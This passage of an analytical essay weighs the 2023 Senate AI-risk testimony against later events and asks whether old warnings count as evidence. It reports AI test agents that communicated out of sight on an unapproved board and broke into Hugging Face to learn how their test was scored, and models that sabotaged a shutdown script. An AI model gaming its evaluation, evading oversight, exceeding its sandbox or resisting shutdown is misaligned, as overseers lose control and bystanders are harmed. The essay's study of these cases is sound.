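So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have detected it only about one time in three. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warned readers not to treat the result as an estimate of the worst case, since newer and more specialised models already existed. Later analysis of the participants' conversations supports that warning. Homeland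 Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises a study by the research groups SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. Better models could give better advice.

The results are different for tasks done on a computer. In a 2026 experiment, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) puts the number of novices at 57. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It also compares a trial of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which found a 2.53-fold improvement, and several earlier trials that found no significant effect. AI seems to help a good deal with reading and calculating,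 and much less with work done by hand.

Developers' own reports don't settle the matter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which a few novices had five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's model or a rival, Kimi K3. The company admits that the sample was small and included "a significant outlier", and that the results were not statistically significant. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial was too weak to show whether they do.

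Amodei's prediction was conditional on guardrails not being put in place, and some now have been. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to make biological weapons, Hindustan Times reported. The United States has since brought in rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These are the kind of guardrails Amodei asked for, so if no attack happens, he can say that they worked. The laboratory trial ran its models without the classifiers, so it is a rough test of what happens without guardrails.

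On that evidence, Amodei was about right on how much the systems would know, but he expected novices to be able to use that knowledge sooner than they could. The conclusion about novices could change, because no published laboratory trial has tested the models of 2026, the third year of his prediction.

### The election of 2024

Blumenthal asked each witness about immediate threats to the next election. Amodei mentioned deepfakes and propaganda. Bengio worried that somebody could cheaply retrain a freely available model to act as an internet troll. Russell feared that a foreign power could give a model everything a person had ever published, ask it for disinformation aimed at that person, and "do that for a million people before lunch".

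None of them said how likely this was or how many votes it might change. A week later, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a working group of the US government's AI advisory committee that misuse would pose "direct threats" to the democratic process and national security within one to three years. That window closed in August 2026. "Direct threats" is too vague to score, because even a single fake recording is a direct threat of some sort.

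At a 2023 hearing, Senator Klobuchar worried about fake Bidens and fake Trumps. Something very close to this happened in January 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had commissioned the call, and regulators fined him $6 million. Biden still won the primary easily, although his name was not on the ballot.

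In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. They found no intention to deceive in half of them, and argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI-made content accounted for less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that year and had seen no sign that its models had helped them win large audiences.

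Both companies have an interest in saying that little happened. The evidence is also a poor test of Russell's fear, because these counts mostly cover material that many people saw, and a lie written for one reader might never reach a fact-checker. Still, a campaign aimed at a million people would probably have left traces, since some of them would have shown the messages to journalists or the police. The witnesses correctly described what the tools could do, but they had much less evidence about the effect on an election, which depends on what voters already believe and whom they trust. Hinton's advice about radiologists failed in a similar way.

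### Human-level AI

Bengio gave the senators two versions of his timeline for human-level AI. In his spoken testimony, he said it "could be within a few years or decades", which sets no end date. In his written testimony, he gave a range of "a few years to a couple of decades", which runs to about 2043, and defined human-level AI as AI comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks.

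Senator Blumenthal shortened the experts' forecast for superhuman AI. "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," he said, adding that it was perhaps just a couple of years off. Bengio immediately corrected him, saying that there was a lot of uncertainty and that it could also take a couple of decades. The senator's summary therefore doesn't represent the forecast of all the experts at the hearing.

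Bengio's range is so wide that it can hardly be proved wrong before the 2040s, so its holding up for three years is little evidence that it is right. Only the short end can be tested soon. Bengio said that a period of about five years worried him most, because regulators would need longer than that to prepare, and five years from the hearing is July 2028. He also told Blumenthal that his calculations suggested good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", but he didn't explain the calculations, so nobody can check the figure.

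Bengio made a riskier prediction about what machines still lacked. He wrote that Hinton believed researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought machines had something like intuition but still lacked parts of reasoning. He suspected that a breakthrough on those parts could be close. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and other companies soon followed. This seems to support Bengio's prediction, but it fits Hinton's view at least as well, because o1 was a large language model with a lot of extra training and no fundamentally new design.

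### What Russell thought language models could not do

People who quote Russell on Turing seldom mention that his written testimony includes several pages on the weaknesses of language models. Such a model "cannot deliberate for an extended period", Russell argued, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then has to produce a word. It also has no memory except the text in front of it. Both descriptions are accurate, but a model can work around these limits by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Each new word brings another pass through the layers, and the text so far serves as a notepad. Reasoning models such as o1 do this for thousands of words.

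Russell's example of addition has held up less well. He wrote that despite millions of examples in their training data, and many hundreds of full explanations, language models were "still unable to perform multi-digit addition correctly". That wording was too strong even in 2023. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had reported that the model got two-digit sums right every time and three-digit sums right about 80 per cent of the time. It got only about 9 per cent of five-digit sums right, so his claim was accurate for long numbers. A model that writes out its working can now carry digits from column to column, and a chatbot can also run a short program that adds numbers of any length exactly.

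Russell also wrote that "further scaling of data and computing power" would probably not produce AGI on its own. He thought at least three conceptual breakthroughs were still needed: a consistent internal model of the world, a way of learning that accumulates discoveries, and the ability to plan and manage activity over long periods. He gave the example of LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from over a billion light years away after centuries of advances in physics. He saw "not even the beginning of an idea" of how language models could do anything similar.

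Nobody has refuted Russell's sentence about scaling, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Developers built much larger systems, but they also added training by trial and error, access to tools and step-by-step written reasoning, so scaling was never tested by itself. Russell's definition of AGI also requires a machine to match people in every relevant dimension, which no system clearly does. He was less right about where the missing pieces would come from. He expected to find them among ideas "largely developed outside the deep learning framework", but companies have made most of their progress by extending language models.

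Russell also quoted an opposing view from Demis Hassabis, who said that planning, reasoning and memory were missing, that his company was working hard on them, and that the chatbots of 2023 would look trivial in a couple of years. Whether they now look trivial is a matter of judgment, but a chatbot that only talked and often failed at long sums does look primitive beside one that can reason at length and run programs. Hassabis's view was a better guide to 2025 than Russell's. Where Russell underestimated the technology, he weakened his own case for urgency, so those mistakes are hardly evidence of alarmism.

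### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2023, Russell proposed a kill switch for AI systems that copy themselves or hack into other machines. His written version would require providers to withdraw from the market any system that did such things. They would also need a proven way of terminating the system and every copy of it, and would have to use it on detecting certain conditions. He took the idea from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, published in 2018.

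In July 2026, three years after the hearing, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. According to METR's investigation, the agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that their operators had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident resembles the reward hacking that Amodei and his colleagues described in 2016 using the example of a cleaning robot.

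Russell's proposal showed foresight. He named a specific behaviour, said the law should deal with it and described a remedy, at a time when a senator could still say that a spreading AI model sounded a bit like science fiction. But the case shows gaps in the remedy. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI worked out only on the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible. A duty to switch a system off when the provider detects a break-in achieves little if the provider learns of it a week later. Withdrawal from the market also does nothing about a system that is still being tested and is not yet on sale.

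Amodei also came close. He told Blumenthal that developers would "probably" at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, run their tests, think a system was safe and then discover that it wasn't. He had in mind a test that misses a danger, and wanted a way to recall the product afterwards, whereas at Hugging Face the harm arose from the test itself.

Amodei also got the order of events wrong. At the hearing he placed biological misuse, his "medium-term" risk, two to three years away and "truly autonomous" systems, his "long-term" risk, somewhat later. When Blumenthal asked about AutoGPT, an early attempt to make chatbots act on the internet by themselves, Amodei called such systems ineffective for now but perhaps "a taste of the future". By the autumn of 2026 autonomous agents had attacked a real company, while Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* stated that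 there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project or releasing a pathogen. The attack came from a swarm in a badly sealed test, which is arguably not what Amodei meant by "truly autonomous", but his long-term category still produced a serious incident before his medium-term one.

### How people use the warnings of 2023 now

The warnings of 2023 soon began to change as people quoted them. Altman said in May that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Ten weeks later, Bengio told the July hearing that "as Sam Altman said here", if it went wrong "it could go terribly wrong".

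By 2025, advocates were citing the 2023 documents as history, as in the blurb of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Both rely on when the warnings were made, which nobody disputes, and neither shows how the forecasts turned out.

Amodei has renewed his warning without the deadline. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he worries that many malicious people of ordinary ability could rent a powerful AI. If they get an easy way to kill millions, he writes, "sooner or later one of them will do it". This may well be true, but unlike "2025, 2026", "sooner or later" sets no date by which the prediction can be checked. Anyone who quotes the new warning as a continuation of the old one should add that the original period has passed without such an attack.

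The replies come from people who study biological weapons as well as from people who doubt AI. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the first question about terrorism should be "why there is so little of it". Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, points out that making a virus is "not as simple" as putting genetic material into cells and hoping it works. These are good reasons to doubt that a lack of information was ever the main thing holding terrorists back, but they are weaker against Amodei's argument that AI could bring the motive and the expertise together in one person.

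Sceptics who cite the laboratory trial tend to omit that it tested models from the middle of 2025 and could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. Advocates who cite the virology test, on which AI beats the experts, tend to omit how little of that ability carried over to novices in the laboratory. Advocates do have one newer piece of evidence about motive, though it involves conventional weapons. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers at Cambridge reported in July 2026 that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, among other things to help design explosive devices.

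In the same article, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety made a new forecast. He said that his side anticipated a "Mythos moment" for biology, meaning a shock like the one that Anthropic's Mythos model caused over hacking earlier in 2026. He added that there might be another disruption on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, "or a real societal-scale bioweapon incident", in the next year, which means by September 2027. Another break-in at a company would be very different from an engineered epidemic, so if someone later says that this warning came true, it will matter which of them happened.

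## Does a long history of warnings make the warning more likely to be true?

A senator who learned in 2023 that Turing, Wiener and Good had all worried about intelligent machines had some reason to take the danger more seriously. How much reason depends on how likely they were to worry even if AI were harmless. People told stories about creations that turn on their makers long before computers existed, and clever people often worry publicly about new inventions. If such warnings would probably exist either way, they are only weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

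### What a warning is worth

The usual tool for this problem is the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the evidence is in each case:

likelihood ratio = chance of the warnings if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warnings if it is not

Suppose the senator starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a ratio of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 9, which is 5 chances in 14, or about 36 per cent. Evidence with a ratio of 1 changes nothing, however famous the person who gave the warning. All the numbers in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured a ratio for Turing or anyone else.

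| What the senator hears | Combined ratio | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10% |
| One warning that people would give almost as readily if there were no danger | 1.2 | About 12% |
| One warning that is five times as likely if the danger is real | 5 | About 36% |
| Three independent warnings with a ratio of 1.5 each | 3.4 | About 27% |
| Three warnings that all repeat one argument | 1.5 | About 14% |
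| One warning at 1.5, and two from people who partly checked its argument, at 1.2 each | 2.2 | About 19% |
| Three independent warnings at 1.5, and two denials of equal weight | 1.5 | About 14% |

When an expert examines the danger and dismisses it, the odds that the warning is true go down, so an estimate should count dismissals as well as warnings. Samuel dismissed the danger in 1960, and so did the AAAI panel in 2009. An advocate who quotes Turing, Wiener and Good but leaves out Samuel and the panel is counting only the evidence that raises the odds.

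A warning is stronger evidence when the person would have been unlikely to give it without good cause. Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers on neural networks, and Bengio admitted that pride had kept him from thinking about the danger. Their warnings therefore deserve more weight than those of Butler, a satirist who risked nothing by imagining a revolt of the machines. But they started to warn the public only in 2023, and most of the earlier warnings came from people who risked very little by giving them.

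### Who read whom

The citations go back to Butler. Turing ended his 1951 talk by mentioning Butler's *Erewhon*, and Wiener complained in 1960 that people had dismissed Butler's prediction. Good had worked with Turing during the war. The men who met on Lake Como in 1972 to discuss the risks had read Good's paper beforehand, and Vinge quoted it in 1993. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute took its name from the term Vinge popularized for the moment when machines overtake people. Bostrom, who had argued with Yudkowsky on a mailing list in 1998, quoted Good and cited Yudkowsky in *Superintelligence*, which Altman later recommended.

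Russell's written testimony of July 2023 is a similar case. He wrote that the literature on AI safety contains "many scenarios" in which people lose control. The four works listed in his footnote are Bostrom's book, Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, and two that Russell wrote or co-wrote.

Citations show that one writer knew another's work, but not what he would have concluded without it. A warning that borrows its argument can still be worth something. If a second mathematician checks a proof and finds it sound, we should trust the proof more, even though he did not invent it. How much a later writer's agreement adds depends on whether he would have noticed a mistake. Several of these writers also added ideas of their own. Wiener added the problem of a badly chosen goal and the example of an actual learning program, and Good added the machine that designs better machines. The old warnings are therefore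 more than one argument repeated, but they are far from independent. Of the illustrative figures, 19 per cent is probably more accurate than 27.

People's judgments can also be linked even if they haven't read each other. Hinton and Bengio drew partly on what they saw in systems like ChatGPT, which they couldn't have learned from Good or Bostrom. But they are old colleagues who reacted to the same chatbots within months of each other, so if one of them misread those chatbots, the other probably did too. Similarly, the 134,015 signatures on the 2025 statement are not all separate pieces of evidence. The same caution applies to sceptics, since the AAAI panel's reassurance came out of a single set of meetings.

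An expert's authority also matters less to anyone who can follow the reasoning. A senator who understands why a machine might ruin its owner by following instructions exactly can judge that argument directly, and gains little from knowing that Wiener made it.

### Knowing how it turned out

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted his paper in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that said how the war ended, but each was given a different ending, and only one was true. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the passage. The table gives the average answers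 of 100 students in Jerusalem.

| Ending | Estimate by students who did not know the ending | Estimate by students who thought this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real one) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an ending had happened gave it a higher probability than students who were told no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The average likelihood ratio was 1.96, meaning that hearing the result roughly doubled the odds students gave it after reading the same few sentences. It also changed which sentences they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats, and students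 who thought the British had won rated this much more important than students who thought the Gurkhas had.

Fischhoff next asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. On average, they still rated that ending's likelihood 9.2 points too high. He asked another group to guess what students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered, and they overestimated by 8.7 points.

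Later attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful study, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know, and found a fairly large effect.

Nobody can look back on a loss of control, because it hasn't happened, but machines that converse and learn from rewards now exist, and they make Turing's talk seem more prophetic than it could have seemed in Manchester. When Russell complained that humanity had ignored Turing, he was inviting senators to judge how the warning looked to people in 1951, and Fischhoff's students did badly at a very similar task. Readers today also pick out Good's remark about neural circuitry and skip his forty pages on the brain, much as the students decided afterwards which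 sentences had mattered.

Sceptics are also prone to hindsight bias. Hinton's advice about radiologists looks foolish now, but Gans found it compelling at the time. AI risk advocates already know about the bias. Many of them write on the forum LessWrong, which has a page called *Hindsight bias* that describes the Gurkha experiment.

### The warnings nobody quotes

Even a reader with no hindsight bias will go wrong if someone else has chosen the quotations. The early history of atomic energy illustrates this well, because *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects four decades of speculation about it, including predictions that came to nothing.

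The British chemist Frederick Soddy warned during the First World War that a pound of matter might release as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite, and that humanity had to learn to live without war. That warning now seems prophetic. But in 1903 Soddy had also called the Earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only "a suitable detonator" to make it "revert to chaos". That year the physicist Ernest Rutherford joked about a wave of atomic disintegration turning the whole globe into helium. In 1922 another physicist, F. W. Aston, considered whether all the water on Earth might detonate at once, though he thought it too unlikely to take seriously. Someone writing about the origins of the bomb has good reason to quote Soddy's wartime warning but not his 1903 one.

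Searching for a warning after the fact makes it much weaker evidence, as another illustrative calculation shows. Suppose 200 eminent people comment on a new technology, and each has a 2 per cent chance of predicting catastrophe if it is harmless and a 6 per cent chance if it is dangerous. A warning from one person whom the senator chose in advance is then three times as likely if the technology is dangerous, a ratio of 3. But an advocate who searches through all 200 will find at least one warning about 98 per cent of the time if the technology is harmless, and almost always if it is dangerous. The ratio for "an eminent scientist warned us" is therefore only about 1.02, so the senator's 10 per cent estimate of danger should barely change.

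Asking what share of the experts gave the warning, as Michie did in his 1972 poll, would correct this problem. It would also help to know how often eminent people's predictions of catastrophe from other technologies have been right. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of such predictions, which would include Joy's and Yudkowsky's warnings about nanotechnology.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the moonshine

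Russell told the Senate that Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next day. He used the story to argue that nobody could say when the several breakthroughs still needed for AGI would come, but that betting against human ingenuity was "foolhardy". That is a fair use of the story, but he introduced it as "the last time we invented a civilization-ending technology", which assumes that AI is another one.

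*Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* signed "A. F.", confirms that Rutherford spoke in Leicester on the date Russell gives. It praised Rutherford for a "timely word of warning" to people who hoped for power from atoms.

It is less certain whether Rutherford was making a long-range forecast or describing the methods of 1933. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reproduces a passage from *The Times* in which the remark follows a comment about firing protons at atoms. Rutherford called this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", and he was right, because so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it released. Badash and colleagues quote a version in which he limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal". In Russell's version, someone asks Rutherford about the next 25 or 30 years. Neither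 *Nature* nor the passage on the blog mentions this, but Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* quotes more of the *Times* report, in which Rutherford himself raises the prospects 20 or 30 years ahead.

Rutherford may also not have been candid. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played this down because he dreaded the weapon. Rutherford did say publicly in 1916 that he hoped nobody would succeed in releasing such energy until people had learned to live in peace. But he once privately told an old friend not to be alarmed, since atomic disintegration would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet" if it were feasible. Badash and colleagues think he was probably just irritated by wild speculation. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford saw the danger and hid it, so his story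 is not an example of an expert failing to foresee one.

Szilard's half of the story needs more correction. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that scholars dispute the exact date of the idea. Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. More importantly, he did not know of any element that did this. Nobody discovered fission, the process that does this in uranium, until late 1938.

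Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and asked the authorities to keep it secret. Its main example, in which carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth with the help of double neutrons, would not have worked. A reader of the blog noted that Rutherford had proposed double neutrons in 1920, so the idea was less eccentric than it sounds. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium, but Szilard cut that claim. Wellerstein thinks it would have been reasonable to dismiss Szilard at the time.

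Katja Grace, who later founded AI Impacts, interviewed Wellerstein about this in 2014 for MIRI, which was looking for people who had prepared early for a predicted danger. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he wondered whether a visionary is just "a crank who later turns out to be correct". He added that most accounts make Szilard look like an unambiguous visionary by leaving out his mistakes. Szilard's fame is therefore also a product of selection, since we remember his idea because the discovery of fission five years later made it workable.

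*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, simplifies the story in the same way. It moves from Szilard's idea in 1933 to a conversation in which the physicist Enrico Fermi calls a chain reaction "Nuts!" and then puts the chance at 10 per cent, without mentioning that scientists discovered fission in between. Fermi gave his answer in 1939, when Szilard had a real candidate element. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that someone can sometimes know before everyone else that a drastic change is coming. Szilard did see the possibility first, but in 1933 he did not know whether any element would sustain a chain reaction.

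The story does show that a confident denial from the greatest expert in a field can be wrong, or at least can mislead. The New York Review of Books reports that Szilard himself objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. So LeCun's or Ng's confidence should not reduce anyone's estimate of the risk to zero. But the story gives no reason to believe one warning over another, because eminent people also dismiss cranks.

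The discovery of fission is a poor example of a failure to imagine danger, because Soddy, Aston and others had discussed the release of atomic energy before large audiences for decades. Badash and colleagues found that fission still came as a shock, and that the prospect of a bomb prompted little moral reflection in 1939. Decades of general warnings had not prepared physicists for the specific discovery.

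### The best case for citing old warnings

The argument has a stronger form, which doesn't depend on counting famous names.

The age of earlier warnings can remove a reason for ignoring present ones. If the warnings of 2023 were only marketing or panic, they would be about equally likely whether or not the danger was real, and so would be little evidence of it. Neither marketing nor panic explains Wiener's warning in 1960 or Omohundro's in 2008, so the fear must have some other source, and a senator should look at the reasoning before dismissing it. This argument defends the idea better than it defends the people who now repeat it, because a company can exploit an old fear as easily as a new one.

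An advocate can also point to predictions that came before the evidence. Omohundro described machines that resist being switched off seventeen years before Palisade Research saw models sabotage a shutdown script, and Amodei and his colleagues described reward hacking before it became a common problem. Later observations are a real test of these predictions because the published texts can't be revised in hindsight.

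How much such a success should raise the senator's estimate depends on how many steps in the argument remain uncertain. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that capable machines will tend to resist shutdown, and a 20 per cent chance that this tendency, if it exists, will end in catastrophe. Together these give a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from this cause. If experiments proved the tendency, her estimate would rise to 20 per cent. Moving it further would require evidence on whether engineers can keep such behaviour in check.

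Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so a model that resists shutdown may be copying the warnings. This complication did not arise in physics, because Szilard's patent could not affect how uranium behaved. Russell's example of a model that may have absorbed a goal from human text was an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages telling a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. A model that copied its resistance to shutdown would be no less dangerous, but its behaviour would be weaker evidence for Omohundro's theory, which is about any goal-seeking machine, including one not trained on human writing.

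The last part of the defence is that a neglected danger can be worth preparing for even when it is unlikely. When Fermi called a 10 per cent chance a remote possibility, his colleague Isidor Rabi replied that it is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Yudkowsky and Soares quote this approvingly but add that a sufficiently remote possibility would not be worth thinking about, so the defence still depends on some estimate of the odds.

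Szilard's preparation helped to some extent. When he heard about fission, he saw at once what it might mean, and he soon confirmed by experiment that it releases extra neutrons. He persuaded American, British and Danish physicists not to publish on chain reactions. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot published anyway, but the practice of reviewing papers for security continued and became part of the wartime bomb project's secrecy system. Szilard's five years of preparation had taken only some thought and a patent application. He had hoped the British authorities would pay for experiments, but they did not.

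He is only one case, though. Grace asked Wellerstein for other people who had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it. Wellerstein could think of predictions, such as war with nuclear rockets, but not much that people had done in response except build the weapons.

Neglect also becomes a weaker reason to work on a problem as the problem gets more attention. When Omohundro gave his talk in 2008, hardly anybody was working on how to keep control of capable machines, so a little extra effort could have made a large difference. By the autumn of 2023 the Senate was holding a forum on doomsday scenarios, and two years later the warning was on the cover of a book for the general public.
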